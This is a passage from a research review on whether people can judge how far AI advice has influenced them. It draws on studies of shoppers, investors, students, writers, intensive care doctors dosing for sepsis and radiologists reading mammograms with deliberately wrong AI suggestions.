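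On average, a summary moved both ratings about 0.6 of a point in its own direction. It had more effect when it came before the reviews, but the reviews had about the same effect whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, shoppers moved further towards the reviews.

The shoppers also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful each had been. Wang and colleagues had registered their main analyses in advance but not their comparison of these rankings with the measured influence, so it is exploratory. Shoppers did tend to give a better rank to a source that had moved them more, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.23. (It is negative because the best rank is 1.)

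In most of their mistakes, shoppers gave the reviews too much credit. In 27.8 per cent of cases, the summary changed a shopper's likelihood of buying more than the reviews did, but the shopper ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mistake occurred in 4.8 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people who said they discounted the summaries were influenced by them without recognising it.

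One of the totals behind this conclusion needs checking. Wang and colleagues report that the summary had more influence than the reviews in 27 to 28 per cent of cases, but their other figures suggest about 39 per cent. Shoppers ranked the summary higher in 15.6 per cent of cases and were wrong in 4.8 per cent, which leaves 10.8 per cent in which they were right. In another 27.8 per cent, they ranked the reviews higher when the summary had actually influenced them more. The reported total matches this last group alone. The difference may depend on how the researchers counted ties, which must have been common, because between 23 and 60 per cent of ratings did not change at all, depending on the source and on whether the summary and reviews conflicted.

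How often shoppers could have been right without any insight depends on the total. A shopper who always ranked the reviews above the summary would have been right in about 61 per cent of cases if the higher total is correct, and in about 72 per cent if the lower one is. The shoppers were right in 67.4 per cent. They may therefore have had little idea which source had moved them on a given product, and have answered largely from a general view of what ought to matter, such as one shopper's comment that "I listen to people over AI". The estate agents seem to have done the same.

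Helpfulness is also different from influence. Suppose a shopper reads a negative summary of the camera and then four negative reviews that describe the same faults. The shopper's rating drops after the summary and stays there after the reviews, so the measure attributes the whole drop to the summary. But the shopper may have been convinced only after reading the complaints in customers' own words, and would then be right to rank the reviews as more helpful. The reviews alone might also have produced the same low rating, in which case the summary made no difference in the end. A shopper can therefore answer the ranking question correctly and still appear to underestimate the AI's influence.

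### Investors who felt the influence

Asking people directly whether an AI influenced them gave a more encouraging result. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) recruited 240 people in the United States who had invested in shares. Each ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4 and then ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that investors could reasonably rank in any order and assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend.

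For half of the investors, the AI tied its case to their circumstances, such as their age, occupation, income and values. It might link a company's slow, steady growth to how long someone had until retirement. Everyone heard the same evidence and arguments about the companies, in the same order. Separately, the researchers varied whether the AI matched its tone to the investor's personality, but this had no clear effect on decisions.

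The personalised arguments raised the share of investors who changed their ranking, from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. Investors who heard them also reported more influence on their decision, averaging 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.46 for the others. Their reported influence was about 0.4 standard deviations higher, and their actual movement towards the AI's ranking was about 0.3 standard deviations greater. Their opinion of the AI did not detectably change on any of seven measures, including how intelligent, trustworthy and correct they thought it was, so asking only about trust would not have revealed the influence they noticed.

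Unlike most reviewers, these investors had recorded their own ranking first, and it stayed on the screen beside the AI's throughout the conversation. If they then changed it, they could infer that the AI had influenced them. A pharmacist who opens a case with the AI's reply already written lacks this useful cue.

Even so, differences between individual investors were less clear. Those whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40), but they did not feel significantly more influenced (a correlation of 0.12). Part of the first correlation is unavoidable, because someone who already agreed with the AI could not move closer. Such a person might still truthfully report being influenced if the conversation made them surer of their ranking. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29). They also moved further,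 but that difference was not significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

Rahman and colleagues doubt that such awareness is enough to protect people. Their experiment cannot settle this, because the investors reported the influence only after giving their final ranking, when they could no longer change it. It is also unclear what they needed protection from, since every ranking was defensible and it is sensible to consider a person's circumstances when investing.

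### Following an assistant known to be unreliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people a much better reason to resist the AI. In their first experiment, 123 American students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a GPT-4.5 assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each discussion, the student answered again and then learned the correct answer.

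The fifth question was always one the student had been unsure about. The assistant argued against the student's original answer and was right for about half of the students. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The table compares students whose assistant had been right on all of the first four questions with students whose assistant had been wrong on all four.

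| | Answers revealed, assistant always right | Answers revealed, assistant always wrong | Answers not revealed, assistant always right | Answers not revealed, assistant always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who adopted its answer to the fifth question | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| "Would follow its advice" (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| "Said things that were wrong" (1 to 7) | 3.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

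Students' opinions of the assistant mostly matched their behaviour. When they learned the correct answers, they thought less of an assistant that was always wrong and followed it less often. The same was true in a later experiment with GPT-5 and adults from the general public. People rated an assistant that had always been right at 5.4 out of 7 and followed it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 and 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time.

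The exception is the group that had seen the assistant fail four times in a row. These students rated their willingness to follow its advice at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent of them had just adopted its answer. Some would have changed their minds anyway, because they were so unsure of their original answers. Their confidence averaged 21 per cent, on a scale where 0 means a pure guess, and Jones and colleagues estimate how often such people would switch by chance:

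chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2 = (1 − 0.21) / 2 ≈ 0.40

About 40 in every 100 students might have switched answers without the assistant, and it therefore seems to have changed the answers of about 20 more.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like monitoring without control. The students had noticed that the assistant was unreliable, but this had only a limited effect on what they did. The pattern is stronger among the students who never learned the correct answers. They could partly tell that the always-wrong assistant made more mistakes, yet they followed it just as often as the always-right one.

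In a third experiment, the last question for each of 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the questions with it and learned the correct answers, 67 per cent gave in to an assistant that had always been right before, but only 21 per cent gave in to one that had always been wrong. So students did resist a bad assistant when they had a firm answer of their own, which suggests that people may fail to act on what they have noticed because they lack one. For example, a pharmacist may know that an AI system is poor at adjusting doses for kidney disease and still approve its dose because they have no better figure.

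Learning the correct answers was still necessary. Among students who did not learn them, 48 per cent abandoned a confident, correct answer to side with an assistant that had always been wrong, compared with 38 per cent for one that had always been right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students nevertheless rated the always-wrong assistant as less persuasive. That rating may have been accurate for the session as a whole, because when the assistant disagreed with them during the first four discussions, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 48 per cent of the time when it argued for a wrong one.

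Jones and colleagues consider whether the reverse could also happen, with people basing their opinion of an assistant on how they had behaved. A student who remembers rejecting several of the assistant's arguments might conclude that it is often wrong. The student's rating of the assistant would then be another judgement inferred from a cue, not knowledge the student had failed to use.

These findings may not fully apply to judged reliance, because the students rated the assistant and not themselves. A student who said they would not follow its advice might have known they had just done so, or might have believed they had reached the answer alone. The students also gave their ratings after the fifth question, when those in the first experiment had just learned whether the assistant's last answer was right. And because the figures are group averages, the students who rated the assistant lowest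 may not be the ones who followed it.

If some students did know they were relying on the AI, that knowledge could have prevented a mistake only if they acted on it, for example by looking up the answer or asking a colleague. The researchers had told them not to consult other sources, so they could do neither, and they earned nothing extra for being right.

### Writers and the origin of their ideas

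Writers have a further difficulty, because the AI's words can become part of their own text. In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, running the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set it up to favour one side of the argument. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

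Unlike someone discussing a question with an AI that openly defends an answer, a writer who accepts a few suggested words at a time may never face a claim that they have to accept or reject, and they remember writing the finished post. Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion". They also asked writers whether the suggestions were balanced, and whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". These are separate questions, because a writer could notice the slant without realising that it had affected their own view. The shift in opinion was measured by comparing groups, so no individual writer's answer can be checked against it.

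In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked writers whether each idea had come from them or the AI, an answer researchers can check item by item. In 2025, they had 184 people come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it for an idea, they had to paste the idea from the chat and could not type their own.

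About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and how sure they were. The last column of the table shows how much surer they were when they were right than when they were wrong.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source correctly identified | Average confidence (0 to 100) | Extra confidence when right |
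|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 | 10.6 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 79 | 5.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80 | 1.7 |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 80 | 0.8 |

When participants had written their own sentence about an AI's idea, they identified the source correctly only 38 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss. They claimed most of those ideas as their own. Their confidence was about 80 out of 100 and nearly the same whether they were right or wrong, so it could not have helped them decide which answers to check.

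Participants also made the opposite mistake, so they were not simply taking credit. When the AI had written the sentence, they attributed more than a third of their own ideas to the AI. A better explanation is that they judged the idea by the wording. They saw only the sentence during the test, and 58 per cent of them said they had used features of the writing, such as its tone, grammar or length, to work out the source. Style is a reasonable cue to who wrote a sentence, but it misleads people about who thought of the idea when the idea and the sentence have different sources. Showing participants the original ideas might have improved their answers.

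Participants also had little sense of how well they had done overall. They overestimated how many ideas they had classified correctly by about 12 per cent, and those who thought they had done well were hardly more accurate than the rest. They judged their performance somewhat more accurately for the sentences, and they also remembered the source of the sentences more often.

Waiting a week may therefore do more harm than good when people judge where an idea came from, although Zindulka and colleagues tested only one delay, so their results don't show how fast people forget. Pharmacists are most at risk of misjudging the source when they rewrite the AI's recommendation for a patient in their own words, because a week later the wording would suggest that the advice was theirs from the start. A saved copy of the AI's draft could correct that mistake.

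## Intensive care doctors given AI dosing advice

Intensive care doctors are experts, unlike most of the students, shoppers and writers whom researchers have asked about an AI's influence. But they often have no correct answer to check a decision against. In sepsis, for example, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines leave much of the choice open, so experienced doctors may choose quite different doses for the same patient.

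A system called the AI Clinician suggests a dose of each. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in the United States. It divides a patient's stay into four-hour blocks, matches each block to one of 750 typical states, and recommends the doses it estimates would give patients in that state the best chance of survival. Nobody can be certain whether a particular recommendation was right, because a patient who died might have died on any dose.

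Researchers therefore struggle to judge whether the AI's dose was right, or whether a doctor was right to accept it. They can still measure how much doctors rely on the AI, because this doesn't require knowing the correct dose.

### How far the advice moved the doses

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to set hourly doses for 16 patients presented on a computer. The first four patients were for practice. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For the others, they also saw one of three things: what colleagues had prescribed in similar cases, the doses suggested by the AI Clinician, or those doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five patient features that most influenced the system's choice of a matching state.

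For each patient, some doctors saw only the clinical data and others saw additional information, so the researchers could compare their doses.

| Information added to the clinical data | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

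The AI's doses clearly affected the doctors' doses, and the explanation had no measurable additional effect. But the shifts include any difference from the comparison doctors, up or down, so they partly reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors. The 70 ml shift among doctors who saw colleagues' doses was not statistically significant, and some of the 90 ml shift may also reflect such disagreement. The figures also don't show that doctors find an AI more persuasive than their colleagues, because the two sources suggested different doses.

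Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient whether or not they had advice, so they could not have used the time they spent on a case to judge how much they had relied on the AI.

The doctors' years of practice had almost no correlation with how close their doses were to the AI's (0.001 for fluid and −0.086 for vasopressors). Their enthusiasm for AI, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not reliably predict how closely they matched the AI either. Other research is more mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 11 studies of whether expertise affects what clinicians do with AI advice. Seven found no clear relationship, and four found that experts agreed with the AI less often than novices.

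### What a usefulness rating measures

After the last patient, the doctors rated how useful the explanations had been, from 1 to 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues doubted that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations. That doubt is reasonable if a designer wants to know whether an explanation will change prescriptions, but the lack of correlation is much weaker evidence that doctors don't know what influenced them.

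A doctor could find an explanation useful because it showed that the advice was poor. Several participants commented that the features listed made no physiological sense. Someone who noticed this and ignored the AI's dose might sincerely rate the explanation highly, and the lack of a correlation would then not be evidence about their self-knowledge.

The doctors' low ratings of the explanations may have been about right, since adding an explanation did not shift doses any further. Doctors still in training rated the explanations 2.22 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors rated them 1.97. If the explanations affected hardly anyone, there would also have been little real variation in their effect for the ratings to correlate with.

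The study measures how closely doctors followed the advice by the distance between their dose and the AI's, which reflects agreement as well as reliance. It compares this imperfect indicator of reliance with a rating that does not measure how much doctors thought they relied on the AI.

### Where the doctors looked

In a later experiment, the researchers replaced the computer task with a simulated ward that had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, chose doses, and then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation on a large screen. The researchers had invented the recommendations, making four safe and two unsafe through extreme over- or underdosing.

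*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of these doctors looked. The doctors wore glasses that recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended doses. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

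Doctors' ratings of the four explanations did not correlate with how much they had looked at them. The GPs' accounts of their decisions did resemble what they had chosen to look at, but the eye-tracking study is too small to establish that the intensive care doctors had less self-insight. With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. Some explanations were also mainly text and others mainly graphics, and a doctor may need to look longer at a paragraph than at a chart they find equally helpful.

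Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the doctors knew what had influenced them. The researchers also used the weight of advice to measure how far each doctor moved towards the AI's dose, and found no strong evidence that this was related to where the doctor looked.

The explanations could not have helped doctors much in spotting unsafe advice, because the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case.

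### Refusing the AI's dose

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the prescriptions from the same experiment, so it is not independent evidence. It covers all 38 doctors, including the half who had no usable eye-tracking data. The doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 cases (46 per cent) after seeing the AI's advice. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered doses without the advice, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

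The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe doses and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The study's summary gives 92 per cent for the unsafe doses, which includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29 per cent does not include such requests, so 83 per cent is the fairer figure to compare it with. Doctors had wanted senior help in 40 per cent of cases before they saw the AI's advice.

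Stopping 83 per cent of unsafe advice is a good result compared with some other studies. Nagendran and colleagues cite one in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. But the unsafe doses in the simulation were deliberately extreme, and the doctors had just chosen their own doses to compare them with. They did not look back at the patient, monitor or chart any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, perhaps because the dose alone was enough to alarm them. A moderately wrong dose would have been harder to spot.

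Festor and colleagues say they designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians and had independent specialists check them. That is enough to justify calling extreme doses unsafe even when nobody knows the best dose, but it would not be enough for borderline doses, where the label could be only an opinion.

A doctor who refuses to let a machine give the AI's dose is judging the AI, and can still be influenced by it. The doctors' own vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Their fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 ml per hour) than after safe advice (80 ml per hour). The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Like the estate agents who valued a house below its listing price, a doctor who had refused a dangerous dose could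 feel independent even if their own prescription had moved part of the way towards it.

Some doctors may have sensed that the AI was swaying them and asked for help because of it. Requests for senior help rose to 57 per cent after unsafe advice, and the doctors it influenced most tended to be among those who asked. But a doctor who was unsure from the start would also be more likely both to change the dose and to ask for help.

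### What doctors say while deciding

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating four sepsis patients on a computer, three of them with AI advice. Thinking aloud should capture more than a rating at the end would. The researchers found four patterns.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
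| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of every recommendation |

A clinician who negotiated might accept the AI's vasopressor advice but add fluid, or agree with the plan but wait a couple of hours to see whether fluid alone worked. The patterns did not seem to depend on seniority, and both clinicians in the Trust group were senior doctors.

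The clinicians' choices matched the AI's on both fluid and vasopressors about 42 per cent of the time when they saw its advice and 33 per cent of the time when they did not, so most of the agreement probably did not come from relying on it. Explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful but did not make them agree with it more often.

The advice may also have led clinicians to change their usual treatment without adopting the AI's recommendation. They made the same choice as most senior doctors 63 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent with it, though the drop was not statistically significant. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation.

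Clinicians who negotiated rated the advice more useful than the others did (4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8). Unlike in the dosing experiment, rated usefulness was associated with a pattern of use. But the researchers identified the patterns largely from what clinicians said, so both measures depend on self-report. They put clinicians in the Ignore group if nothing in the transcripts showed the advice affecting a decision. That group could therefore include clinicians who didn't notice that the AI had influenced them.

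Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied 25 doctors training in intensive care and found that an AI can affect a decision just by mentioning a treatment. One patient had a lot of excess fluid, and every version of the AI mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove it. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these versions, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The comparison group was so small that the difference could be chance, but one doctor noticed the influence and said that they would not necessarily have thought of diuretics otherwise. In many other cases, doctors agreed with something the AI had displayed but denied that it had affected them. The researchers took them at their word and did not count these as cases in which the AI had confirmed a doctor's plan. Some of the denials were probably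 correct, but we cannot tell which from the transcripts.

### Choosing a plan the AI did not name

A larger trial suggests that AI advice can change a doctor's plan even when the doctor doesn't adopt the recommendation. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States four to six difficult cases each. For each case, they chose one of 14 to 16 plans that combined a fluid decision with a vasopressor decision. Each physician had AI advice for all but one case, in only one of three formats: a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid.

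Five specialists had rated every plan beforehand. Their ratings are the best available standard for judging the physicians' choices, but the specialists had to settle 28 of the 88 by discussion because their first scores were too far apart. The table shows how often physicians chose a plan with the top rating for that patient.

| Advice | Chose a top-rated plan | Would have done so by always following the advice |
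|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The AI's advice on these cases was often poor, yet physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They did not do significantly better than physicians without AI.

To find out why, the researchers looked at which plans physicians had chosen instead. They called a plan adjacent if it matched the AI's on either fluid or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. When the single recommendation was poor, the share of physicians choosing an adjacent plan rose from 25.5 per cent without AI to 38.8 per cent with it. When the recommendation was good, that share fell from 48.7 to 21.3 per cent. The researchers call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that surprising advice made physicians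 reassess the patient and then move part of the way towards the AI's plan. The idea needs another test, because they added this analysis after collecting the data and the rise after poor advice was not significant by itself, though the difference between the two changes was.

If this is right, doctors would find this kind of influence very hard to notice. Suppose the AI recommends stopping both fluid and vasopressors. A doctor who would otherwise have given some fluid and one vasopressor now stops the fluid but keeps the vasopressor. The doctor remembers disagreeing with the AI, can give a sound medical reason for it, and has prescribed a plan that the AI never recommended. But the AI changed the decision about fluid, and the doctor has no record of having intended to give any.

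The doctor could not work it out from the final plan either, because about a quarter of physicians chose an adjacent plan without any advice. On the trial's figures, the poor recommendation accounted for at least a third of the adjacent plans that physicians chose after seeing it:

(38.8 − 25.5) / 38.8 ≈ 0.34

The others might have chosen the same plan anyway.

Doctors may find the influence of warnings even harder to notice, because a doctor who dismisses a plan before seriously considering it has little to remember afterwards. When the list of plans to avoid included a good one, the share of physicians choosing a plan from that list fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

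Some physicians were aware that the AI had influenced them indirectly. After each case in the trial, they could select any of eight ways the AI had affected their thinking. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely to say it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. In written comments at the end, seven physicians said the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me".

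These reports come closer to measuring judged reliance than anything else in the sepsis studies. But Sivaraman and colleagues compared them between advice formats and did not check each physician's report against that physician's choices. Selecting "second-guess" also describes what a physician was thinking, but not how much their plan changed.

### Asking about the dose itself

It would be better to ask doctors what dose they would have prescribed if they had not seen the AI's suggestion. Their answers would be in the same units as the prescription, so researchers could compare them with what doctors actually prescribe without AI.

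The 2023 dosing experiment could have included this question with little extra work. Suppose doctors without advice give a patient an average of 100 ml of fluid an hour, and doctors who see the AI's dose give an average of 190. If the doctors who saw the AI's dose say they would have given 160 without it, they are acknowledging only 30 ml of the 90 ml increase, which would be direct evidence that they underestimate their reliance. If they say 100, they are judging their reliance accurately as a group, whatever rating they give the explanation.

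Testing individual doctors is harder. In the simulated ward, each doctor stated a dose before seeing the AI's, so they could answer by remembering their own first dose. If the advice is on the screen from the start, a researcher could use policy capturing, as with the GPs.

Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run the system in real time in four British intensive care units. According to the study details on Syfrah, each time doctors evaluate the AI's advice, they record whether they will modify their prescription because of it. This comes close to asking doctors whether they are relying on the AI, because it concerns their own decision for a particular patient, which a usefulness rating does not. But a yes or no cannot show how much the dose changed, and a doctor who reads the AI's figure before settling on their own may sincerely answer "no" even if the figure influenced them.

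## Radiologists shown wrong AI readings

Researchers can usually establish the correct reading of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, from a biopsy, years of follow-up or the agreement of specialists. They can therefore deliberately include errors in the AI's advice and see who accepts them, which is hard to do with advice on sepsis doses. Radiologists also range from beginners to people with decades of practice, so these experiments can test how much expertise protects reviewers from accepting wrong advice.

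Most of the experiments use BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The relevant categories run from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very likely to be cancer). Categories 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy.

### Accuracy at three levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with details of the three groups from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

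| Group | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | About 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong AI readings, the least experienced radiologists got two or three right on average, and the most experienced got five or six. Even people who had read mammograms for a decade were wrong more often than right, which Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America was surprising.

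When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that checked only those cases could not have distinguished beginners who were copying the AI from experts who agreed with it.

The radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 with wrong AI readings they would have got right alone. The experienced group's advantage may come partly from knowing the right category more often, and only partly from resisting the AI. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on these readings. Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial of more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Dratsch's experiment shows that wrong AI advice can mislead experts, but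 it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

The inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own readings than the more experienced ones were. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they gave their own skill a median rating of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy a 9. Their rating of themselves looks realistic for people with five months' practice, but their rating of the AI looks too high, since it had been right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms. However, a 9 on such a scale may not mean 90 per cent.

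People who rate themselves so far below the AI would probably admit to relying on it. But this finding compares groups, so it doesn't show whether beginners felt less sure on the 12 images where the AI was misleading them.

### Cancers the AI did not mark

An AI can also mislead a reader by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases in which it marked something that was not cancer.

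On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent when they read alone to 39 per cent when they used the AI. For a typical reader, that is a drop from ten cancers found to five or six.

On these cases, readers also fixated on points in the image slightly less often with AI, at 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' interpretation that the readers put less effort into searching. The rates cover the whole case, so they don't show whether readers looked less at the place where the cancer was.

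The AI had therefore affected the search before the reader gave any verdict. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, cases with no AI marks took a median of 25 seconds to read. At the measured rates, a reader would make about 12 fixations in that time without AI and 11 with it. Readers probably could not have noticed such a small difference.

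A reader asked afterwards how much the AI had mattered would remember an ordinary search that turned up nothing. They would not remember accepting a suggestion, because the AI had not made one. Similarly, if an AI's reply leaves out a dangerous interaction between two medicines, a pharmacist may check and approve every sentence without knowing that they would have thought of the interaction if they had started without the AI's reply.

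But such a small change in eye movements seems unlikely to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. They would have had a doubt that they could, in principle, have noticed and remembered. Counting fixations cannot distinguish these readers from those who never looked at the cancer.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately, and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Looking less at the rest of the breast saves effort when the AI has marked the right place but is dangerous when it has not. The two cases presumably feel the same, so even a radiologist who knew that their search had changed would not know whether to worry.

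The readers in the British study coped better with false alarms. Among the 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared a median of 39 per cent with the AI and 21 per cent without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but two did with the AI, even though it had marked three regions. The AI had given those regions low scores of 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

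This result makes the finding about missed cancers harder to interpret. If the readers had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, whatever the AI showed them. Taib and colleagues had no group that read the cases twice without AI, so they cannot rule this out. However, eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which a general shift between the rounds would not easily explain.

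### AI advice before or after the first reading

Radiologists can form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, which should make its influence easier to notice. In a 2026 study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI and a heat map of the areas that had most influenced it. The phases were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly changed 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category, an error small enough to be plausible.

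| | Followed wrong advice shown first | Gave up a correct reading for wrong advice shown second |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| AI recommendation and heat map | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two columns count different things, so their similar rates are limited evidence that forming an opinion first gave little protection. When the advice came first, the 65 cases may include mistakes the radiologists would have made alone, so the AI may have caused fewer than 65 errors. When it came second, the count covers only cases in which a radiologist started with the right answer and then gave it up. The radiologists' unaided readings of the other mammograms were correct about 86 per cent of the time. If their first readings here were equally accurate, about 155 of the 180 were correct, and the AI overturned roughly 39 per cent of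 those.

A radiologist who reads the images before seeing the AI's category can tell afterwards whether they changed their answer, as could the investors who ranked the companies before hearing the AI's case. A radiologist who sees the AI's category first can't tell, because they have no initial answer to compare with their final one.

When the wrong advice came first, the two most experienced radiologists followed it in 18 of 60 readings (30.0 per cent), compared with 25 of 60 (41.7 per cent) for the two least experienced. With only two people in each group, one unusually cautious radiologist could account for the difference.

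Heat maps roughly halved both kinds of error, but they may help less in practice. The radiologists always used them in the last phase, after they had already seen every mammogram twice. If the researchers changed only the AI's category and left its heat map alone, the map would also have contradicted the false category, for example by highlighting nothing in a breast the AI had supposedly found suspicious. When a real system makes a mistake, its heat map is likely to fit the mistake. The interface in Dratsch's experiment could display a heat map, as AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) shows, and wrong suggestions still misled most of the radiologists. Explanations also had no measurable effect on the intensive care doctors' doses.

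### Influence in both directions

When clinicians record an answer before seeing the AI's, researchers can measure more than agreement. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, applies a set of such measures to four studies of medical diagnosis, covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The paper defines influence as the AI's capacity to change a user's decision or their confidence in it. One of its simplest measures divides the number of changes the AI induced by the number of recommendations it gave. The rate of agreement, which was as high as 81 per cent, also includes cases in which the clinician had already reached the AI's answer.

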